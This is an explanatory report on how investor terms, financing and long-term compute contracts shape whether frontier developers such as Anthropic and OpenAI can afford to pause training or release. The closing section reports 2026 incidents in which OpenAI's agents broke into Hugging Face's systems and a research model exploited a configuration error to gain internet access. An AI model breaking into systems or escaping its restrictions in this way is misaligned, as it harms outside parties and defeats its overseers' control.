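# How investors, financing and compute contracts constrain an AI developer's decision to pause

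## How frontier developers are financed

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the largest companies that do little else. Google and Meta also train such models, but can pay for them with advertising revenue. Training takes a lot of compute, which means chips, data centers and power. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes more. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from other companies and pay for it with a mix of sales revenue and money from investors and lenders.

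A developer that concludes a model is too dangerous to continue with may pause, which means voluntarily halting the model's training, internal use or release for safety reasons. During a pause, the developer still owes rent on its compute, and its investors still hold shares they bought expecting growth. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November 2026. How much this constrains the decision depends on what the developer stops, who supplied the money, and on what terms.

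### What a developer can stop

Halting a training run does not reduce current revenue, because the developer can keep selling its existing models. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to how much they use Claude (The Indian Express, 2026), and none of that usage depends on a model still in training. Anthropic has tried a short pause of this kind, delaying the start of training for a new, advanced model by more than a month while it improved its protections against theft of its technology.

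Halting internal use means that the developer's own staff and software agents stop working with a model, often one that no customer has yet. Again the developer loses no sales, but its research slows. That matters more than it once did because developers now use their models to build the next ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus as basing the company's core business plan on using its models this way.

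When a developer pauses release, the effect on revenue depends largely on whether it withholds a new model or withdraws an old one. Withdrawal cuts revenue at once, while withholding leaves existing sales in place but puts growth at risk. OpenAI's results in late 2026 give a rough idea of the size of that risk, because customers received its new model, GPT-6.2, coolly and it brought in little new business. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article, OpenAI's annualized revenue (subscriptions and recent usage projected over a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook.

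Two months is a short time, though, and customers can switch developers. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a market commentary, cites a Journal chart in which OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, fell from nearly 60% after the September launch of GPT-6 to the mid-30s. A long pause in training also becomes a pause in releases, because a developer that trains nothing for a year will have nothing new to release the year after.

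### Revenue, cash and valuation in late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss (the loss before financing items) of $10.9 billion, while Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The revenue figures are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). In September a figure of $70 billion circulated for OpenAI's annualized revenue before Freedom Bunker and others put it at about $50 billion, and partners' sales seem to explain this difference too. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June, as Mint reported from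 the prospectus. Its listing in November raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from privately placed shares, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). By 3 December the shares traded 45% above the listing price, which implies a valuation of roughly $2.2 trillion. OpenAI, still private, reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, and investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November.

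### Who supplies the money, and what they can do

Private investors buy shares in a company that is not listed on a stock exchange. They cannot easily sell those shares, and the company's charter determines how much voting power they have. They can sue if the company breaks its agreements with them. Their everyday power is to refuse the next round of funding, which quickly hurts a company that spends more than it earns.

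OpenAI scaled back a funding round in the autumn of 2026. It had set out to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but ended up seeking at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had received about $11 billion by 6 November, according to *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times. Two investors told Reuters that the original target valuation had been $1.5 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Bloomberg attributed investors' caution to worry about spending on data centers and about new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections. The episode shows that investors in a leading developer do hold back, but it is not evidence that they do so because of a pause.

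A convertible note is a loan that the investor can later swap for shares. Until the swap, the holder is a creditor who can demand repayment when the loan falls due; afterwards, the holder is a shareholder. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google lent Anthropic billions of dollars in this form. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares that noteholders could claim, and accounting rules record such a rise as a loss. These changes in value, on notes and similar instruments, made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026, but they took no cash out of the company. Its operating loss for the same six months was $693 million. If a pause had lowered the valuation while the notes remained unconverted, Anthropic would have recorded a gain under the same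 rule. The net loss is therefore a poor guide to whether Anthropic can afford to pause.

Strategic partners are companies that invest in a developer and also do business with it. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's funding round of early 2026 and the chip maker Nvidia $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026); SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, committed another $30 billion. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and both, like Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares held primarily by such partners. A disappointed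 partner of Anthropic therefore has little voting power, but it can sell Anthropic less capacity when a contract comes up for renewal, promote a rival model, or stay out of the next funding round.

Lenders and bondholders receive interest and their money back but no share of the profits, so they care about little besides repayment. thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. If the borrower misses a payment or breaks another term of the loan, the lender can call a default. A pause is not by itself a default unless the contract makes it one.

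Public shareholders can sell within seconds. A sale takes no cash out of the company, since the buyer pays the seller, but if selling lowers the share price, raising new money becomes more expensive and the pay of employees who hold shares falls. Public shareholders can also vote, within any limits the charter sets, and can sue if the company misled them.

Customers also supply money, on looser terms than any other source. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut usage or leave with limited or no notice (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026).

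### Five terms, with an invented company

Suppose a developer called Alder rents chips from a cloud company under a *take-or-pay* contract, which obliges the buyer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Alder expects to use $100 million worth a year and commits to paying at least $80 million. If it then pauses training and uses only $30 million worth that year, it still has to pay $80 million.

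The cloud company rents its building from a property firm. The property firm created a separate company, a *special-purpose vehicle*, which owns only this data center and has borrowed $900 million to build it. If the rent stops, the lenders can take the data center, but they have no claim on the property firm's other buildings.

The lenders want a warning before things get that far, so the loan contract contains a *covenant*, a promise about the borrower's conduct. This one requires the vehicle to collect at least $1.25 in rent for every dollar of debt payments due. Payments are $100 million a year. When a smaller tenant leaves, rent drops from $130 million to $110 million, or $1.10 for every dollar due. This breaks the covenant, even though the vehicle can still make every payment on time.

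A *default* is a failure to keep the terms of a loan, such as a missed payment or, in this case, a broken covenant. It typically lets the lenders demand immediate repayment of the whole $900 million, which the vehicle does not have. Lenders often prefer to waive the breach in return for a fee or a higher interest rate, because a half-empty data center is hard to sell.

An investor has promised Alder $300 million in three *tranches*, or portions, the second of which is due when Alder releases its next model. Alder holds the model back for safety reasons, so the investor does not pay the second $100 million, and nobody has broken a contract. OpenAI's November 2026 funding round also came in stages, but Bloomberg's report describes a share sale that was still under way and mentions no such condition.

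### The path of a dollar

According to OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, the company had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion. Revenue therefore covered about 38% of costs, and investors' money had to cover most of the rest, though not all of it, because some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash. Cape Fear Advisors calculate in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of all costs went to one supplier, Microsoft. That includes $10.59 billion of research and development spending, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in total, against $7.5 billion on the cost of revenue, which is largely the cost of running models for users. A pause in training would therefore affect the larger part of the spending without reducing current income.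 It would save a great deal of money if the developer could hand the compute back.

So about 50 cents of each dollar an investor puts in reaches the cloud provider. The amounts after that are only illustrative. The provider buys chips and electricity and, if it doesn't own the building, might pay 10 cents in rent to a data-center owner. The owner might then pay 7 of those cents to its lender in interest and repayment. Lenders can finance the chips as well as the buildings. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor platform's reconstruction from June 2026, lists a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that stays off Anthropic's balance sheet and whose arrangers spread the financing among several lenders.

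The lender relies on the rent the owner collects, the owner on the cloud provider, the provider on the developer, and the developer on its investors and customers. Hindustan Times noted that OpenAI is a major customer of both Nvidia and Oracle, a cloud company. Some companies appear twice in this chain. Amazon, for example, invests in developers and also sells them compute.

If a developer pauses training but keeps paying its bills, everyone below it in this chain still receives what they are owed. The pause may change the developer's next order, and with it the valuation of every company that was counting on one. If the developer stops paying, the losses pass down the chain to lenders who have no contract with the developer and no say in what it trains.

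### Afford, forbid, fear

Three separate questions decide whether finance stands in the way of a pause, and people often run them together.

Whether a developer can afford to pause depends on its cash and its bills. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, and at that rate the reserve would have lasted about seven years without revenue. That rate will rise, because Anthropic has signed for more than $475 billion of compute over the next seven to ten years. Kahn quotes the company on these commitments: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

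OpenAI has less financial room to pause. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue of $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If revenue stayed at November's annual rate of $50 billion and costs did not fall, the 2027 cash burn would rise to about $95 billion, and at that rate $130 billion would last about sixteen months. This calculation is pessimistic about costs, since fewer users cost less to serve, but it also assumes that the whole $130 billion is available to spend. On these figures, either company could pay for a training pause of a few months, but a long halt to new releases would be harder to finance, especially for OpenAI.

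Whether anyone can forbid or reverse a pause depends on legal power: who appoints the directors, who holds the votes, and what a contract allows a partner to do. A right to be paid gives less control over the developer than a right to give it orders. For example, a cloud provider with a take-or-pay contract can sue for its minimum payment, but it cannot make the developer train a model.

*Do the people who decide fear the consequences too much to try to pause?* Even when no contract is involved, directors and executives may drop the idea before anyone objects because they expect a lower valuation, a failed funding round, staff departures or a rival's gain. This is the hardest of the three to observe, because a pause that nobody proposed leaves no record. Public statements are weak evidence on it, and Anthropic's point to different answers. On the day its shares began trading, its chief executive,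 Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", WGCU reported. After a close reading of the prospectus filed three weeks earlier, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

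## What compute contracts require

A pause in training saves a developer money only if its suppliers take capacity back or charge less for it, and Anthropic's largest contracts mostly don't require them to do either. Anthropic described these contracts in a registration statement filed on 26 October 2026 and added figures in amendments on 2 and 10 November. OpenAI has published no comparable account, so most of what outsiders know about the terms of compute contracts comes from Anthropic.

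### The minimum payment

Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Both are take-or-pay contracts. Anthropic must pay any shortfall, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a September draft of the prospectus. Mint's *Explained* calls this payment a true-up.

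The cost of a short pause under such a clause depends on when the developer must pay for any shortfall. If Anthropic settles with Google once, at the end of the term, it could leave chips idle for six months in 2027 and make up the spending before 2033. A company whose demand is growing might then lose very little. If the contract sets a separate minimum for each year, Anthropic would lose the money it had committed for those six months.

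Anthropic leases the machines themselves from Broadcom, a chip company that helps design Google's AI chips (tensor processing units, or TPUs). Each lease lasts five years, and the total is about $161.2 billion before interest, which Anthropic owes whether or not the machines run. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic may cover eligible lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes instead of paying cash, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), which relays a Fortune report. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but the rate is 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. A training pause would probably not trigger the higher rate, but withholding new models long enough to hurt sales might.

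### Start dates, ramps and late delivery

Payments usually start small and grow as the supplier delivers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and also owns a frontier developer, SpaceXAI (some reports call it xAI). Under the terms Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's May prospectus, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity came online. Nscale, a neocloud (a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips), can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Microsoft's minimum began in November 2026, and AMD, another chip maker, is due to deliver its first capacity in 2027.

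A pause of a given length becomes more expensive with each year of deliveries. On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed $70.7 billion of payments due in the year to 30 September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about four times its rate of compute spending in the first half of 2026, at which its mid-2026 reserve would have lasted seven years. At the new rate, the reserve would run out considerably sooner. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gives $447.5 billion as the total due by the end of 2030 in the amendment of 2 November, which leaves roughly $116 billion a year from October 2027.

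Anthropic could probably pay the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 even if it paused training. If revenue held steady at the third-quarter level of about $17 billion, a year of it would nearly cover that bill but leave nothing for salaries and other costs. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September, before its listing raised more. By 2029, it can pay its bills only if revenue has grown a great deal, and a long halt to releases would put that growth at risk.

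Anthropic buys compute capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It has therefore usually contracted for the chips well before it knows how dangerous the model it trains on them will be.

Anthropic can leave the Nscale contract if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, and it can drop any portions of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft fails to deliver. These rights might arise during a pause, but Anthropic cannot plan on them because they depend on a supplier's failure.

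### Leaving early

Anthropic can leave most of the contracts only after an *uncured material breach*, which is a failure by the supplier that defeats much of the contract's purpose and that the supplier doesn't fix within the time allowed. The table lists the amounts in the October filing and the exit rights as Tom's Hardware summarizes them.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
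|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion (at least $121.3 billion in the 2 November amendment) | April 2026 to July 2033 | After Google's uncured material breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | After Amazon's uncured material breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After Microsoft's uncured material breach, or for undelivered portions |
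| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent, before interest | Five-year leases, some from 2026 and more from 2027 | On default only |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion; about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After missed delivery or availability targets, or uncured material breach |
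| Lambda (a neocloud) | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | For $34.9 billion: if Lambda does not secure the facility lease in time. Otherwise: after missed delivery milestones or uncured material breach |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion; no fixed dollar commitment | First capacity in 2027 | After AMD's uncured material breach |

Only the SpaceXAI contract lets Anthropic leave for any reason. If Anthropic gave notice in April 2027, it would owe about $9.3 billion for the three-month notice period, at the full monthly rate, and nothing after that. Once the initial periods are over, Anthropic is therefore bound to pay SpaceXAI only about one-thirteenth of the $120.5 billion.

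SpaceXAI can also give notice, which would leave Anthropic with less compute. Anthropic told prospective investors that access to compute would be the main limit on AI development. Flexible capacity is also more expensive. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 because demand had outrun its long contracts, and Infobae reports that Anthropic described the price as much higher. Suppliers insist on long terms because they must build or buy capacity before they can rent it out, as Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) explains, and many borrow to do so. A developer can make a pause less expensive by signing shorter contracts, but it then pays higher prices for compute and has a less certain supply.

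A customer can sometimes pass its compute capacity to another company without ending the contract. It can *assign* the contract, so that the other company takes its place, or *sublet* the capacity, renting it out while remaining liable for the bill. Cloud contracts commonly require the supplier's consent for either, since the supplier chose its customer partly for its ability to pay. A pausing developer that obtained consent and found a willing taker could recover some of its costs.

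### Safety pauses, force majeure and government orders

A *force majeure* clause excuses a party from its duties while an event outside its control, such as a war or a flood, prevents it from performing them. A voluntary safety pause does not qualify, because the developer chose to pause and can still pay. Many clauses also expressly exclude duties to pay money. None of the exits that Tom's Hardware lists for Anthropic is for safety.

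When no clause covers an event, US courts apply general rules. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets these out in its *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981). The rules may excuse a party from performing if an event makes performance impracticable or destroys the party's main purpose in signing, as long as the event was not the party's fault and both sides signed on the assumption that it would not happen.

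A developer that pauses after discovering a danger no responsible company could ignore has a weak legal case for not paying for its compute, because the discovery does not prevent it from paying. The case is weak even if the developer can reasonably argue that, morally, it had no real choice. It would also find it hard to claim that everyone assumed the models would be safe. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the first of the prospectus's 88 risk factors warns that Anthropic's models have behaved, and may again behave, in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

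A government order to stop training would put the developer in a better position, though perhaps not a good one. The *Restatement* treats such an order as something the parties assumed would not happen, which removes one obstacle to excusing the developer. But the order must also make performance impracticable, and the developer's main duty as a customer is to pay, which an order to stop training does not prevent.

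The developer could argue instead that the order had destroyed its purpose in renting the chips. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. An order against training would affect the larger share of that spending. But a supplier would reply that the same chips can serve customers, and that Anthropic has more demand than it can meet. If the government ordered Anthropic to switch off all its models, that reply would fail and the case for an excuse would be much stronger.

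An order that closed the data center itself would help the developer most, because the supplier would struggle to charge for capacity it could not deliver. An order to stop would help least if the developer had first broken a safety law, because it would then have trouble showing that the order was not its fault. A developer that had lobbied for the order might have the same difficulty.

The parties can agree to different terms. A developer could negotiate a clause that defers its minimum payments during a safety pause or any halt that a regulator orders. The supplier would want something in return, particularly if its lenders were relying on those payments.

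### Why the published totals differ

Reports in autumn 2026 put Anthropic's commitments at between $450 billion and $900 billion. Some of the increase came from new contracts, but much of it came from including more items in the total.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | End of 2025 | Non-cancelable hosting and computing commitments |
| Over $417 billion | Early 2026 | All long-term commitments at that point |
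| At least $518 billion | September draft | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceXAI and AMD |
| About $450 billion | October draft | Cloud computing agreements |
| More than $475 billion | 26 October filing | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda |
| $782 billion to $807 billion | 26 October filing | The same six, plus Broadcom, AMD and an estimate for future TPU capacity |
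| $895.4 billion | 2 November amendment | Purchase commitments and leases through 2045 |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November amendment | The same, updated |

The two earliest totals come from Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) instead dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025 and adds $125 billion to $150 billion of reserved future capacity, for another total of $542 billion to $567 billion.

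The commitments in the September draft add up to the $518 billion total. Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and Broadcom ($161.2 billion) account for $413.7 billion, and SpaceXAI (up to $84.5 billion) and AMD ($20 billion) bring the sum to $518.2 billion. The first four make up 80% of that sum, which explains the statement that about 80% of the total was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic can cancel the SpaceXAI contract, and the AMD contract specifies no fixed sum.

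The Wall Street Journal's $450 billion figure comes from a later draft but is lower, apparently because it leaves out the Broadcom leases. Adding them gives about $611 billion, which is consistent with the "over $600 billion" in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), a summary of the Journal's report. Asianet also calls the whole $450 billion non-cancelable, but the Journal's text, as quoted by thezvi, says this only of the bulk of the deals.

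The $475 billion that the journalist Kahn reported and the $807 billion that MarketWatch calculated both fit the same filing. The six cloud contracts total $475.8 billion. The larger figure adds Broadcom's leases, AMD's $20 billion and the top of the estimate for future TPU capacity ($150 billion). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) rightly warns against treating the larger figure as a fixed liability, since it mixes minimums, maximums and estimates.

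Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing. The amendment of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion, which excludes the future TPU capacity counted in the $807 billion. Without that capacity, the deals named in October come to $657 billion, about $238 billion less than the new total. A higher Google minimum explains about $7 billion of the difference. Some of the rest may come from Anthropic Direct, a program under which Anthropic leases capacity in data centers that partners run for it. UA.News reports $125.2 billion of lease payments in connection with the program, though this sum may overlap with the Broadcom leases.

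Infobae reports that $213.8 billion of the official $895.4 billion total is subject to termination rights or to unmet conditions, such as financing, facilities and regulatory approvals. That leaves about $682 billion without such a qualification. If Anthropic wanted to pause, it could not count on getting out of all $213.8 billion, because it can use a termination right when it chooses but has no control over whether a supplier gets a building permit. Mint counts another $150 billion to $175 billion, outside the official total, in arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment.

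### Announced deals and binding ones

A developer can end up owing more under a compute contract than it first announced. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. In Anthropic's later filings, the minimum was $31.4 billion in the September draft and $44.9 billion a month later.

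Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic had signed for $35 billion of capacity at a planned data center in Texas. This is probably the part of Lambda's contract that depends on the facility lease, which is worth $34.9 billion and which Lambda and Anthropic have the same right to cancel. Nscale's deal, reported at $45 billion, also appears in the filing at nearly the same value, "up to" $44.6 billion. Tom's Guide mentions a $50 billion data center investment with Fluidstack, announced in 2025, that is missing from Tom's Hardware's list of the deals named in the filing. It may be among the deals that the filing mentions without describing.

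OpenAI's commitments are harder to assess. It rents compute from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and others, but it has filed for a stock market listing only confidentially, so the public cannot compare its announcements with the minimums and exit rights in its contracts. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) lists three of its deals from that autumn, which were a five-year, $300 billion partnership with Oracle, six gigawatts of computing power from AMD and ten gigawatts from Nvidia. Only the Oracle deal has a stated price. The other two are given in gigawatts, a measure of electrical power, so it is unclear what OpenAI would owe if it took less. CNA reports that SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX are to share the cost of Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan, with OpenAI.

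Reports in 2026 put OpenAI's compute total at about $600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion. Such totals are a poor guide to what OpenAI would owe during a pause unless they separate signed minimums from plans. Anthropic's published total rose from $518 billion to $807 billion in four weeks, and about half of the increase was an estimate for capacity due in 2028 or later. If a developer can lower its total without paying anyone, the part it removed was never binding, unlike a commitment it can leave only by paying or waiting for the supplier to default. A downward revision is therefore good evidence that a developer can shrink its plans, but not that a supplier would release it from a contract like Anthropic's with Google.

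## Reusing, reselling or exiting compute during a pause

Anthropic's suppliers mostly don't have to take capacity back, so the cost of a training pause depends on what else Anthropic can do with the chips. In late 2026 it could have used many of them to serve customers, who wanted more computing power than it had. Renting them to another company would be harder, and the most likely renter would be a rival.

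### How much capacity a training pause frees

A large training run is a single job spread over tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips need very fast connections and usually sit at one site. Inference consists of many small, separate jobs that a developer can spread over many sites. A cluster built for training can therefore run models for customers, although part of its expensive network is wasted. A scattered inference fleet is poorly suited to training a large model. Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, has hardware needs somewhere in between, because much of the work is running the model.

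Moving chips from one job to another takes engineering work, especially if the model has never run on that type of chip. Anthropic should find this easier than most developers because it already uses four types, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and manages them as one pool.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of its $8.95 billion compute bill on serving paying customers and at most $640 million on free access to Claude, according to Tom's Hardware. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending, down from at most 44% a year earlier, even though revenue had grown fourteenfold. At least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Pausing only training would free just part of that compute, since staff could keep using Claude and researchers could keep running experiments. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute among these uses,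 so it is unclear how much a pause would free.

In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cited an estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute. It also calculated that a training run about a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI had not carried out such a run, but the calculation suggests roughly how much capacity a developer could free by stopping one.

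### Serving customers and doing other research

Serving customers is the most profitable use of the chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not keep up with demand in the spring of 2026, when paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. It was still short of compute in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers. Extra usage could bring in a third as much revenue per dollar and still more than cover the cost of the compute.

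Customers might not want all the freed compute at once, though. If a pause freed half of Anthropic's compute and it all went to paying customers, customers' share of the total would nearly triple, from 27% to 77%. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that pace, demand would take about eight months to grow by the same factor, and Anthropic has more capacity arriving during that time.

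A developer can use spare chips for safety research, which brings in no money but may shorten the pause. Researchers often need to run the model that worries them, so a pause that also covers internal use stops some of this work. There may also be too few researchers to design experiments for so many chips. The developer can also train smaller models to sell, but methods that improve a small model often improve a large one, so this may bring it closer to the model it decided not to build.

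None of these uses hands compute to a rival.

### Renting capacity to another company

Few companies can use tens of thousands of AI chips at short notice, and most of those that can are frontier developers or the cloud companies that supply them. A developer that sublets its training clusters is therefore likely to speed up a competitor. It may accept that if it paused only because its own model was unsafe, but if it thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, subletting defeats much of the purpose of the pause. It could forbid the tenant to train frontier models on the chips, but the tenant would pay less for them and could still move its other work onto them, freeing its own chips for training.

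SpaceXAI's rental to Anthropic shows that a frontier developer can rent its clusters to a competitor for a large sum, in this case about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. According to the prospectus that Willison quotes, the contracts cover capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, two large clusters owned by SpaceX, and SpaceXAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. SpaceXAI was therefore renting out capacity alongside its own training, not during a pause.

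Unlike SpaceX, which owns the clusters, Anthropic would be subletting other companies' capacity. It would probably need consent from its supplier, and perhaps from the lenders who financed the equipment. It would also have only about six months to offer, compared with SpaceXAI's three years.

Short-term compute was expensive in the third quarter, so a company subletting spare chips might have recovered everything it was paying for them, even on a short lease. But Anthropic was a large buyer in that market. If it paused, it would stop buying and start subletting a large amount of compute, so prices would probably fall.

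Google's TPUs are riskier to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies use them, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said, according to UA.News. TPUs are the largest part of Anthropic's commitments. Google uses TPUs for its own models and would be an obvious customer for any capacity Anthropic gave up, but it also competes with Anthropic.

### Delaying delivery, buying out contracts and leaving chips idle

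A developer facing a long pause could ask its suppliers to deliver later. For some of Anthropic's leased TPUs, lenders release money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the machines arrive, according to the research organization Epoch AI. The lenders expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. They might be more willing to agree to a delay because they would not yet have paid for the later machines. Broadcom might be less willing if it had already ordered the chips, and the lease gives Anthropic no right to a delay. Delaying deliveries also wouldn't help with chips that are already running, which a training pause frees first.

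Developers can withdraw more easily before the capacity is built. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a planned expansion of their data center site in Abilene, Texas, and that Meta was interested in taking it. OpenAI was not pausing for safety reasons, but the case suggests that a developer can give up planned capacity when demand is strong, and also that a rival may take it.

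A *buyout* is a payment to end a contract early. When demand for compute is strong, the supplier can quickly rent the capacity to someone else for more, so it should accept a small fee, but the developer would struggle to get capacity back after the pause. When demand is weak, the developer could easily find new capacity, but the supplier would want most of the remaining payments before ending the contract. A buyout therefore makes little sense for a six-month pause under a contract that runs until 2033.

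Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI contract on 90 days' notice, so the price of leaving is fixed at about three months' rent. Suppose it pays $3.1 billion a month, pauses training for six months and gives notice on the first day. It would save about $9.3 billion, the rent for the last three months of the pause, but would lose the clusters permanently. SpaceXAI could then use them to train Grok.

A developer that leaves its rented chips idle may save some electricity but still owes the rent. Idling is the most expensive option, but it ensures that neither the developer nor a rival uses the chips for training. The developer could get the same assurance for less money by using the chips to serve its own customers, if demand were high enough.

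### What stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026, for periods of 11 days to more than a month. In July, OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a restricted way to execute code and then reviewed its workloads one by one.

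OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold when OpenAI published this account on 18 August, though smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI said elsewhere that the pause "did not halt all research".

Some of the freed capacity probably went into safeguards. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its more secure computing environments first, and its expanded monitoring needed extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference it covered. The company wrote that its stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not quantify the cost.

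OpenAI's second halt was wider, covering training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. It began after a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the halt began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September, which may be a misprint for the 20th.

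OpenAI kept some systems running during those 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also barred internet access for frontier training by the time it announced the restart on 23 October.

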